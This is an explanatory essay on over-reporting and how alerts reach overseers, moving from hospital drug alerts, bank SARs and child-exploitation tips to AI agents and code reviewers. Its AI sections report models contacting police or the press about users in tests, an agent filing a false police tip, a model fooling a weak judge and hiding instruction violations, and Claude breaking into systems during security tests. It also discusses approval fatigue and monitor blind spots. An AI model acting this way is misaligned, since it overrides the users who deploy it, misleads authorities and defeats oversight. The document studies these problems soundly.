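Presenting reports better can help the recipient without asking anyone to report less. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose software used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. At one hospital, every warning interrupted the doctor in the same way. The other hospital's software sorted the warnings into three levels. It blocked prescriptions for the most dangerous combinations, interrupted the doctor but let her continue for the middle level, and showed the lowest-level warnings on the screen without interrupting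 her.

Doctors at the hospital with graded warnings accepted all of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The software didn't let them override those warnings, so the 100% figure isn't evidence of better attention. The middle level is a fairer test because doctors at both hospitals could override the warnings. They accepted 29% with grading and 10% without it. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and Paterno and colleagues measured whether doctors accepted warnings, not whether they were right to. Still, the difference is large, and one would expect it if trivial warnings had been making doctors trust the serious ones less.

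Grading shifts the risk of missing a danger to whoever assigns the grades. If the hospital's list puts a dangerous combination in the lowest level, the warning still appears, but few doctors will read it. The list at least didn't depend on frightened reporters. Reporters who grade their own reports may exaggerate, as some Italian banks may have done when they rated more reports high-risk after an inspection.

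A recipient can also accept one summary in place of many reports. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some medical device makers send periodic summaries of problems the agency already understood well. This saved both sides work, much as pooling reports of heart attacks does in drug trials. But the summaries went into an internal database that the public couldn't search. In 2019, the journalist Christina Jewett reported in Kaiser Health News that this database had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from 2016, while the internal one had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions.

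The FDA's old programme kept summary reports out of the public database, so a surgeon who checked the database would have thought that staplers hardly ever failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released more than 5 million of the old records. It kept a newer scheme, begun in 2018, under which companies can summarise many malfunctions every quarter in the public database but must still report deaths and serious injuries one by one. Most of the harm from the old programme seems to have come from hiding the summaries. But any summary, even a public one, leaves out details that could later show why a device failed.

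### Telling reporters what happened

Feedback should help reporters adjust their thresholds. FinCEN says in the 2026 proposal that when Congress rewrote the money-laundering laws in 2020, it wanted more regular feedback between banks, regulators and investigators so that banks would put their effort where it helped. Banks already get some feedback as a group. In September 2026, for example, FinCEN published an alert on online investment scams and an analysis based on 33,904 reports. Banks can learn from such publications what a useful report looks like, but not which of their own reports were useless.

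Feedback on individual cases can prompt repeat calls instead of reducing over-reporting. Under the 2010 reforms in New South Wales, hotline staff were to tell mandatory reporters whether each report had met the threshold. A teacher whose report fell short could conclude that she was reporting too readily, but some reporters evidently concluded that they should call again.

The NSW Ombudsman warns that people may stop reporting when they see no action or hear little back. A coroner heard evidence that organisations working with families were in effect being "educated" not to make further reports. These organisations may have stopped reporting strong cases as well as weak ones, because they had learned about the department's staffing rather than how good their own judgement was.

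For the same reason, feedback has to distinguish cases where staff looked and found nothing from cases nobody looked into. The department's own records often don't make this distinction. Staff used the label "no capacity to allocate" by default for cases they hadn't visited, including a few in which phone calls or records had settled their concerns. If a teacher hears only that her case is closed, she may think she was wrong about a child no caseworker has seen.

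### Fewer false alarms without more misses

Raising the reporting threshold or charging for reports makes reporters hold back more real cases along with the false ones. This can still be the right choice when the recipient is short of staff, because the recipient may find more real cases among fewer reports, as in the first worked example. New South Wales made this trade-off but didn't get the expected gain in investigations.

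Reducing both false alarms and misses requires telling real cases from harmless ones more accurately. Suppose the reporter in the first worked example learns to recognise 95% of real cases while wrongly flagging only 5% of the rest.

| | Lowered threshold | Original threshold | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 40,580 | 10,800 | 5,900 |
| Misses | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 8.3% | 16.1% |
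| Real cases found in 5,000 random investigations | about 121 | about 417 | about 805 |

American regulators made this kind of improvement easier in September 2026. Banks had worried that talking to a customer about an odd transaction might illegally reveal a SAR. According to Morrison Foerster, the regulators confirmed that a bank may ask what a payment is for or where the money came from, as long as it doesn't disclose the report. The customer's answer can show that a report is unnecessary or, if it is evasive, strengthen a weak suspicion. Asking takes staff time and may warn a real launderer that the bank has noticed him.

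Recipients can make similar quick checks. The NSW Ombudsman examined 380 reports that the department had closed for lack of staff and found that caseworkers often hadn't made simple inquiries first. In a survey, 35% of staff said they had closed cases without collecting information that was reasonably available and necessary for deciding whether the child was at risk. One cause was a rule that staff should generally close a report after 28 days without a visit, which discourages them from waiting for a reply from a school or hospital. Longer desk work on every report would slow the system down further, but a phone call to the school takes much less work than a visit and could move a dangerous case up the list.

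Grading can also bring more serious cases to the recipient's attention without losing the weaker reports, if reporters grade honestly. Training may do the same, as it seems to have done at Merck, although nobody has shown that the urgent trial reports Merck stopped sending included no real dangers. Reducing fear is harder to classify, because it leads a bank to file fewer weak reports and probably to miss a few more criminals, but may also make the bank more willing to mark the weak reports it does file. Investigators could then leave those reports for later without losing them.

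## What changes when an AI does the reporting?

Reporting takes a teacher time and may damage trust, which discourages teachers from reporting every weak suspicion. An AI agent has much less to lose and can write a report in seconds, but somebody still has to read it. Takáts's model suggests that when filing is very cheap, there may be no fine that works, though AI should also make monitoring cheaper, which would help.

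### How an AI differs from a human reporter

Most predictions about AI reporters rest more on argument than on measurement. One prediction is that copies of an AI will make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose five adults each have a 60% chance of noticing that a parent is hurting a child, and their errors are unrelated. All five will miss the abuse about 1% of the time. If five copies of an AI with the same 60% chance see the same evidence and respond identically, they will all miss it 40% of the time.

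When reports come from copies of the same AI, it is also harder for one to confirm another. Suppose one bank customer in 1,000 is a criminal, and each bank reports half of the criminals and 5% of everyone else. If three banks independently report the same customer, the chance that he is a criminal is about 50%. If the three banks run the same AI on similar records, the second and third reports may add almost nothing, leaving the chance near 1%.

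These are extreme cases. Human reporters share training and prejudices, so their errors aren't independent either. Copies of an AI usually see different evidence. Shared errors are also easier to correct. A developer who finds that an AI mistakes poverty for neglect can retrain it once, while a state has to retrain every teacher.

Training can push an AI to over-report, much as the threat of a fine can push a person to. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a similar problem in question answering, where tests that reward lucky guesses teach models to guess. Suppose training deducts 10 points when an agent fails to mention a real problem and 0.1 points when it gives a needless warning. The agent then scores best by warning whenever the chance of a problem exceeds about 1%. This example isn't evidence that today's agents behave this way.

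An AI's reports can still be defensive if the people who deploy it are afraid. For example, a bank that worries about its examiner can set its software to file reports on faint suspicion.

An AI's judgement may be easier to reconstruct than a compliance officer's. An examiner could give the same version of the AI the same records and see what it concludes. She could also run it on thousands of invented transfers to find its threshold for reporting. A bank could then defend a reasonable decision not to report that turned out badly, and would have less reason to report everything. This works only if the bank keeps the old version and its records, and if the AI behaves in tests as it does at work.

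An AI can also attach a probability to every report. The number is useful if, for example, about one in twenty of the cases the AI marks "5%" turn out to be real. Lopsided training could easily teach the AI to exaggerate its probabilities as well as to report more often.

### Software that reports child exploitation

Technology companies have used software to help file reports for years. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material, when they become aware of it, to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to police. Many companies look for known images by comparing each upload's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of those images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent about 21.2 million reports in 2025 and members of the public sent about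 170,000.

When an upload matches a known image, there is usually little doubt about what the picture shows. Police complain more about reports that are true but don't help them find anyone. More than 10% of the companies' reports in 2025, or over 2 million, contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC names twelve companies that made at least 100 reports and had this problem in more than half of them. They include Amazon's AI services, the chatbot company Character Technologies, the image-generation company Invoke AI and Elon Musk's xAI. NCMEC says reports from Amazon's AI services and xAI improved significantly in early 2026, so the problem was probably due at least partly to how the companies filled in their reports.

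Repetition is the other problem, and the benefit of software here is easy to measure. Companies submitted 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, of which only 21.2 million were unique. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Once NCMEC's staff have labelled a file, software recognises later copies, so nobody has to look at them again. Recognising every copy would have cut the number of files to view by more than three-fifths. Repeated reports can still be useful, because an old picture in a new account may identify another offender. For the same reason, an AI that merges duplicate warnings would have to record where each one came from.

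In interviews a few years ago, police officers described something close to signal dilution. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, published in 2024, drew on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and civil society groups. It found that many platforms submitted low-quality reports and that NCMEC had struggled to introduce technology quickly enough to help police sort them. The researchers wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that officers felt they wasted time on some reports while overlooking others that seemed minor but could have revealed ongoing abuse.

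According to the technology blog Techdirt, the Stanford study also collected estimates that 5% to 7.6% of American reports lead to an arrest. The other reports aren't necessarily false, since police may fail to identify the offender or have no time to investigate.

Some police units went further and refused all tips from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports testimony from Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's exploited-children division, that about two-thirds of the country's specialist units had done so at one time because the quality was so poor. Meta had repeatedly reported the same viral images and memes. When someone used a hacked account, Meta's reports identified only the account's original owner, which sent police to the wrong person.

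McNulty testified in a lawsuit against Meta on behalf of an organisation that receives these reports, and she gave no count of the cases police missed as a result. But her testimony is the closest thing in any of these regimes to evidence of recipients ignoring reports after too many false alarms. A unit that refuses every tip from one company also loses that company's good tips. She also said that quality had improved over the previous two years or so.

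According to McNulty, the law requires companies to report but lets them choose what to include. A company can therefore comply with an almost empty report. NCMEC labels a report "informational" if it lacks enough detail for police to act or concerns an image that many people have already reported. These reports made up 37% of the total in 2021, about half in 2022 and 2023, and 22% in 2024, according to *Briefly*, Global Child Exploitation Policy's guide to reporting by platforms. The guide cautions that better reports weren't the only reason for the fall.

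The number of reports also depends on what the law covers. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well. In 2025, enticement reports rose 158% and trafficking reports rose 323%. NCMEC thinks the new figures give a more realistic picture of trafficking, but it doesn't say how many of the added reports were mistaken.

NCMEC's software and staff picked out more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, or about one in 400. A recipient can evidently find some of the most serious cases among a huge number of reports, at least when the reports contain enough information to sort them. It is harder to know how many urgent cases NCMEC missed because they looked ordinary.

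### Will AI make banks file more?

Banks are starting to use AI agents that take a case from the first alert to a finished SAR. In *More SARs, not better ones*, a commentary for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Butler predicts that filings will surge over the next two to four years. She expects a small team that now handles a few cases a week to handle dozens. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo, told her that AI would guarantee more SARs but not necessarily better ones.

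This forecast depends on what banks do with the extra capacity. Analysts already close most alerts without filing. If an AI investigates each alert more thoroughly, it may find innocent explanations that a hurried analyst would miss, and filings could fall.

However, the incentives favour Butler's prediction. Richards said "nobody ever has" got in trouble for filing too much. Butler herself advises banks to file when in doubt, and an AI makes that advice much easier to follow.

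A few banks could produce most of the increase. The largest banks file more than 500 SARs a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week. If one of the largest banks installs an AI that treats a harmless habit as suspicious, such as sending money to relatives every payday, the error could show up in the national total, whereas a human analyst who made the same mistake would affect only her own cases.

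### Agents that contact the authorities

An AI agent with access to email or the web can send a report to an outside authority without its overseer's knowledge. In tests before the 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes tried to contact the police or the press about apparent wrongdoing by its user. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* describes the angry response from software developers. One start-up founder said he would never give the model access to his computer.

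That reaction matters for detection as well as for sales. An agent can't notice fraud in records its user has stopped showing it, just as a doctor can't notice injuries on a child whose mother avoids the clinic.

Critics also worried about innocent users. *Whistle-Blowing Models*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that false positives would fall on people who are merely curious or think differently. Tests that use staged wrongdoing can't settle how often this would happen, because if every test company is committing fraud, they can measure how often the AI misses fraud but not how often it accuses an honest company. To measure false alarms, researchers would need to include honest records that look odd, such as a large but lawful payment to a director's brother.

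An AI sent the police a false report in July 2026, though it wasn't trying to expose anyone. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on a website where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them.

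The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unwanted behavior found, and says the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

The tip was false, but it wasn't defensive, because Claude faced no penalty for leaving the form blank. Nor did it result from a low reporting threshold, since the model had no evidence about the murder. One incident can't establish how often agents do this, but it illustrates how little effort a false report now takes. A filter kept this one from the detectives, but if police start to discard tips that look machine-written, they may lose one from a frightened witness who asked an AI to help her write it.

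### When should an AI company call the police?

Companies that run chatbots also have to decide when to tell the police about a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Ali, 2026) reports that an investigation found the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT.

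In September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, and chose not to tell the police. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested these claims or ever applied such a duty to an AI company.

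Outsiders can't easily judge OpenAI's decision because the company refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October it challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, but this request doesn't create a duty to report (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

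Under any such duty, the base rate of real threats would be extremely low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and that 50 of them will discuss a deadly attack they really intend to carry out. If the company flagged 40 of those 50 and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other users, it would flag about 50,000 harmless people, or 1,250 for every real attacker it flagged.

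It may be right to report every flagged user. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, then under the threshold formula the company should report anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of being an attacker, and the average flagged user has a chance of about 0.08%. If a missed attack is only 500 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.2% and the company should not report the average flagged user. The ratio depends heavily on what the police do after a report. Checking whether someone owns a gun is a minor intrusion, but sending armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story could get someone killed. Users who expect a police visit may also stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, including users who might have accepted help.

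A court considering Tumbler Ridge will know how that case ended, but it will know less about the other users a company flags who never hurt anyone. If the province wins, AI companies may start to report much weaker cases for fear of a similar lawsuit. Pennsylvania's reforms took effect through the separate decisions of many teachers and doctors, but an AI company can change its reporting threshold for every user in a day.

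### Training a model to report on itself

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make a model more willing to report its own failures. The company tested the method on a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model.

1. The model answers a user's request, and the usual scoring system rewards it for being correct, helpful and so on.
2. A separate message asks the model for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
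3. A second scoring system rewards the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the original answer.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote those word counts after its sentences, even though the first sentence didn't have 12 words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this method to an anonymous tip line where offenders can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offence. Few governments would offer criminals such a deal, but a developer can offer it to an AI because the AI gains only a score in training. The method removes the usual reason for hiding a failure but doesn't discourage the failure itself.

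OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of all test cases. The share of violations it hid or overlooked depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

OpenAI doesn't state an average rate for false confessions. That rate would matter a lot in everyday use, where violations should be rarer than in a stress test. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in one answer out of 1,000, confesses to 90% of those violations, and wrongly confesses in 5% of its other answers. Fewer than one in 50 of its confessions would be true, and an overseer who read them all would soon have good reason to skim.

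The scoring rewards the model for accurately assessing whether it followed each instruction, so the model has no obvious reason to confess to everything. OpenAI also tried training with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, and their real quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth about a failure is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

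Most of the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, so harsher penalties would do little to prevent them. A small replication by the blogger abhishuoza supports this. In that experiment, which used a much smaller model, honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. The model stayed honest when its instructions pressured it to lie, unless they included an explicit jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's training).

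OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. It also tests something easier than forthrightness, because the model confesses only when asked and only about its own conduct. The agent in the opening example noticed that someone else had switched off a security check. In a confession, it could truthfully say that it had followed every instruction and still not mention the disabled check.

### The people who approve and read

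Many AI agents ask permission before actions such as deleting a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the users who are supposed to provide oversight approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Agents also produce plans and records of their reasoning faster than anyone can read them.

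The user has a conflict of interest too, because she is responsible for the safety check but also wants the job finished. Caseworkers may leave reports unread when they are tired, but a user in that state is more likely to click "yes" because the agent won't continue otherwise.

Mitchell and colleagues also expect overseers to lose skill. They draw on an argument from 1983 that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready she is when it fails. They cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They warn that careless approvals could also make the agents worse, because developers train models on human feedback and can mistake such an approval for a sign that the action was good.

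The paper is a position piece based on other people's studies, many of which are about older automation or rely on users' self-reports. It makes a plausible case that agents will weaken oversight but doesn't measure how much. Air-traffic controllers kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones, so false alerts don't inevitably make people less responsive. An agent's user often can't see the danger directly, though, as controllers can on their own screens.

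Approval rates are a poor measure of fatigue. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.5% of requests, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. The rates are almost the same, but the second user has allowed every dangerous action. A company could learn more by planting a few requests that a careful person would refuse and counting how many are approved.

AI can also do some of the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 working years to read them. The review found the four incidents that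 Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Finding four known cases again isn't a strong test of how many unknown ones the review would catch. A narrower search earlier in the summer missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The reviewer was also Claude, so if it shares a blind spot with the models it was checking, it could have read a serious case and not recognized it.

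## How should an AI decide what to report, and how urgently?

An AI that notices something odd can interrupt its overseer at once, mention it later or just write it down. It should interrupt when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that there is a problem, L is the loss that prompt attention would avert and c is the cost of the interruption. The rule comes from Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel's *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013), which first appeared in 1999 and dealt mainly with alerts about email.

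Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a faulty program is deleting customer records, which would do 60 units of harm an hour. Its overseer will check her messages in two hours anyway, so alerting her now would prevent 0.1 × 60 × 2 = 12 units of harm on average. The agent can't see what she is doing, but it thinks there is a 70% chance that she is doing light work, when an interruption would do 2 units of harm, and a 30% chance that she is in an important meeting, when it would do 20. The average harm from interrupting is 7.4 units, which is less than 12, so the agent should alert her now. If she were going to check her messages in one hour, the alert would prevent only 6 units of harm on average, and the agent should wait.

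A serious problem isn't always urgent. If someone has switched off a security check in code that ships on Friday, telling the engineer on Tuesday afternoon instead of Tuesday morning does almost no harm. If the code is already running, every hour of delay may matter.

This rule penalizes every interruption, because even a true report takes up the overseer's time, whereas the threshold rule for human reporters penalizes only false alarms.

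An alert can also be worth sending when it contains nothing new. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) separates the value of a piece of information from the value of drawing someone's attention to it. A person may know a fact but forget it just before making a decision that depends on it. An agent that mentioned the security check on Tuesday might need to mention it again on Friday if the engineer is about to release the code and seems to have forgotten.

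### When attention runs short

A report takes time the overseer could have spent on another report, so sending it can mean losing the value of the best report it displaces. Suppose she can handle 20 reports a day, and the k-th most important concern is worth 100/k units if she handles it. The most important is then worth 100, the second 50 and the twentieth 5, and the top 20 together are worth about 360. If a new concern worth 30 turns up, the AI should include it and drop the one worth 5.

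This assumes that someone drops the least valuable report. If the AI sends 21 reports and the overseer picks 20 at random to read, the extra report raises the expected total value of what the overseer reads that day only if it is worth more than 18, the average value of the others.

More reports may also make her less careful with all of them. Suppose she handles every report well when she gets 20 or fewer a day, and each additional report lowers the share she handles well by one percentage point, to a minimum of 20%.

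| Reports sent | Share handled well | Value if she handled all of them well | Value she actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 293 | 293 |
| 20 | 100% | 360 | 360 |
| 25 | 95% | 382 | 363 |
| 40 | 80% | 428 | 342 |
| 60 | 60% | 468 | 281 |
| 100 | 20% | 519 | 104 |

The best number of reports is 25 a day. A 26th would add about 3.6 units but take about 3.8 from the other 25. At 100 reports a day, the overseer has a one-in-five chance of dealing properly with the most important concern.

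The fatigue curve here is an assumption, and the best number of reports depends on it. The AI should send 41 if each extra report lowers the share by half a point, but only 20 if each lowers it by two points. Modest mistakes lose little of the value, however. Sending 41 reports when 25 would be best loses about 6% of it, while sending 100 loses about 71%.

The example also assumes that the overseer is as likely to neglect an important report as a trivial one. If the AI ranks its reports correctly and she stops reading after the twentieth, she gets 360 units however many it sends. A reliable ranking can therefore help more than a limit on the number of reports, but she has to trust it enough to leave the rest unread.

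### Handing cases to people who tire

Researchers who work on "learning to defer" study a similar choice, in which a computer classifying images or transactions has to decide which cases to pass to a person. Experts' accuracy varies during the day, but most early methods treated it as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

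*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that counts the cases it has already given a person. In the simulations, the person's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Because each case affects how well the person does on later ones, FALCON learns to plan ahead and hand over the cases where the person helps most. The developer sets limits on the share of cases the person receives.

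Tracking fatigue helped most when people tired quickly. On a standard set of everyday images, FALCON's average accuracy across different workloads was about 72% with a person who tired quickly, compared with 67% for the best older method. With a person who stayed sharp, the figures were 80% and 79%. The people in these tests were simulated, but one test used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

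Mou and colleagues came closer to real behavior by replaying the answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. Their system learns how a person's accuracy changes during a session and tracks that person's recent results. Its gains over a system that ignored time were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest could easily be due to chance.

Limited capacity matters even if nobody gets tired. Without a limit, a deferral system would send every difficult case to the best expert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system designed to divide fraud alerts among nine analysts and a classifier.

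1. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly. It needs only one analyst's past decision per case to learn this.
2. It gives more weight to costlier mistakes. In the central version of the test, missing a fraud was about 18 times as bad as rejecting an honest customer.
3. It searches for the best way to share out a whole batch of alerts without exceeding anyone's limit.

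Across the tests, this reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The analysts were again simulations.

When the human expert gets tired, these systems let the computer decide more cases. That is sensible for sorting images, but it defeats the purpose if her job is to check the AI. Mou and colleagues warn that it can weaken human oversight when the model is wrong. An agent with a tired overseer could instead put off a risky action until the morning. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system learns how an expert is doing only from the cases it gives her, so if it rarely consults her, it can't detect when she has recovered. Passing her an occasional case would help.

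*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied the idea to coding agents that ask permission before they act. Turan collected 125 possible actions, such as installing a package or deploying code, and labelled each safe, in need of approval or unacceptable. Software gave every action a risk score and passed those that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowered its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

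| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to pass on | Risky actions that got through at that share | Risky actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation used no human reviewers and, as Turan says, the result follows from assuming that reviewers get worse as they review more. It shows that asking about everything can be less safe under a plausible fatigue curve, but it can't show how many requests it would take for this to happen with real people.

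The 64% to 72% range would also be a poor target for everyday use. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, and 83 of the 125 were unacceptable or needed approval. In ordinary work, where far fewer actions are risky, the best share of actions to pass on is probably much lower.

When Turan left fatigue out of the calculation and counted a missed unacceptable action as 50 times as bad as a needless question, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. A designer who assumes reviewers don't get tired can therefore build an AI that over-reports, even if nobody fears blame.

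### An alert, a digest or a log

An AI can save its overseer's attention by choosing the right channel. An immediate alert suits a problem that gets worse by the hour. A problem that needs a decision but can wait belongs in a daily digest, and anything else worth keeping can go into a searchable log.

A digest also combines several concerns into one interruption. Suppose five concerns are each worth 2 units if the overseer hears about them today, and a single interruption does 7.4 units of harm. No concern justifies an alert on its own, but if reading all five together does 9 units of harm, a digest is worthwhile because the concerns are worth 10 in total. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up the values can overstate the benefit when several messages are about the same matter.

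The channels may also need different readers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who correct individual outputs as they appear, developers who look for patterns across many tasks, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. An engineer might receive the alerts, while the team that maintains the agent searches the log for repeated mistakes.

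An overseer may never see a concern that an AI only writes to a log. In 2006, Google began running a bug-finding program over all its code every night and listing the results on a dashboard. The program found hundreds of bugs, but developers rarely looked at the dashboard because it wasn't part of their normal work. In a case described by the trade publication TechBeacon, developers fixed more than 70% of the bugs once the same kind of analysis appeared alongside each code change they were reviewing. If a concern needs a decision, the AI should put it where the overseer already makes decisions.

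Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which the severity of a problem determines what happens next. Up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a proposed code change and mark each problem as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical problem blocks the change. A single warning normally lets it proceed, but several that suggest a pattern of risk can lead the system to withdraw its approval. An engineer can override the system by writing "break glass", for example to ship an urgent repair. Like graded medication alerts, the system keeps its most disruptive response for the most serious problems, so it depends on the AI grading them correctly.

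### What should a report contain?

Each report should cover one concern, however many times the AI has noticed it. If 10 of the 25 daily reports in the attention example repeat the most important concern, the overseer is almost certain to deal with it, but the total value falls from 363 to about 320 because the repeats crowd out other concerns. At Cloudflare, a coordinating AI merges duplicates, drops speculative complaints and reads the source code to check complaints it is unsure about.

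Evidence makes a report easier to check. For the disabled security check, the agent could name the change that switched it off, include a test that now fails and say when the code will ship. But the agent can only include evidence that was saved. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that nobody can read a large codebase in full, so reviewers often have only what the surrounding software has saved for them. That software should therefore automatically record what the agent did, without waiting for the agent to decide what is important.

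Proposing an action, such as "restore the check before Friday's release", also saves time. When Google surveyed developers who had received a ready-made correction to their code, 57% were happy to have it and only 2% reacted negatively. But a tired overseer can accept a proposal without reading the evidence. If the action is hard to undo, the agent should also say what would show that its diagnosis is wrong, so that the overseer has something specific to check.

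The report should also state a probability, which the overseer needs to be able to test. She can group past reports by the probability the AI gave and count how many in each group turned out to be true. If the AI's estimates are accurate, about 10 of 200 reports marked "5%" should be true, though chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. She has to check a random sample from each group. If she investigates only the reports that look worrying, too many will turn out to be true, and she will wrongly conclude that the AI's probabilities are too low.

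An AI's stated probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match actual results, and they should also be higher for strong cases than for weak ones. If the base rate is 1%, an AI that marks every case "1%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which cases to investigate. The overseer should also check the AI's estimates of harm, because an AI with accurate probabilities can still demand too much attention by exaggerating the damage.

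### How precise should warnings be?

Companies that run automated code review have had to decide how many false alarms engineers will tolerate. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's limits for tools that look for likely mistakes in code, mostly without running it. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing useful in response, even if the warning was correct. A check can appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are effective false positives. A check that stops a program from being built must produce none, because it would otherwise block correct code.

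Google enforces the limit with a button marked "Not useful". If more than about 10% of responses to a check are "Not useful" clicks, the company can switch off the check until its developers improve it. Each day in early 2018, reviewers asked for more than 5,000 corrections and clicked "Not useful" about 250 times.

OpenAI has also given up some sensitivity for precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI code reviewer that should comment only when

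P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. This adds an extra charge for false alarms to the basic interruption rule, which makes sense if they also damage trust. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking it takes 5, and a false alarm does damage worth another 10. The comment is then worth making if the chance that it is right exceeds 37.5%. If it would save five hours, the chance has to exceed only about 5%.

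Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. By Google's definition, the other 47% would be effective false positives, almost five times Google's limit. OpenAI's choice could still be reasonable, because Google's checks mostly look for simple patterns while OpenAI's reviewer is meant to analyze what a change does, and finding one serious bug can justify several wasted minutes. A single precision target for every kind of warning would suppress some that are rarely right but very valuable when they are.

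Better judgement can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. An OpenAI code reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run the code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. An AI should therefore do quick checks itself before it takes up a person's time. OpenAI accepts many more false alarms from the automated checks it uses in training, where no engineer has to read them.

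The downside of having a reviewer comment less is hard to measure. Trębacz and colleagues tested sensitivity on bugs that people had already found, so the test doesn't measure how many unknown bugs the reviewer misses. They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. That danger could grow as the comments become more reliable, because engineers would have less reason to check the code themselves.

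### Unlikely disasters

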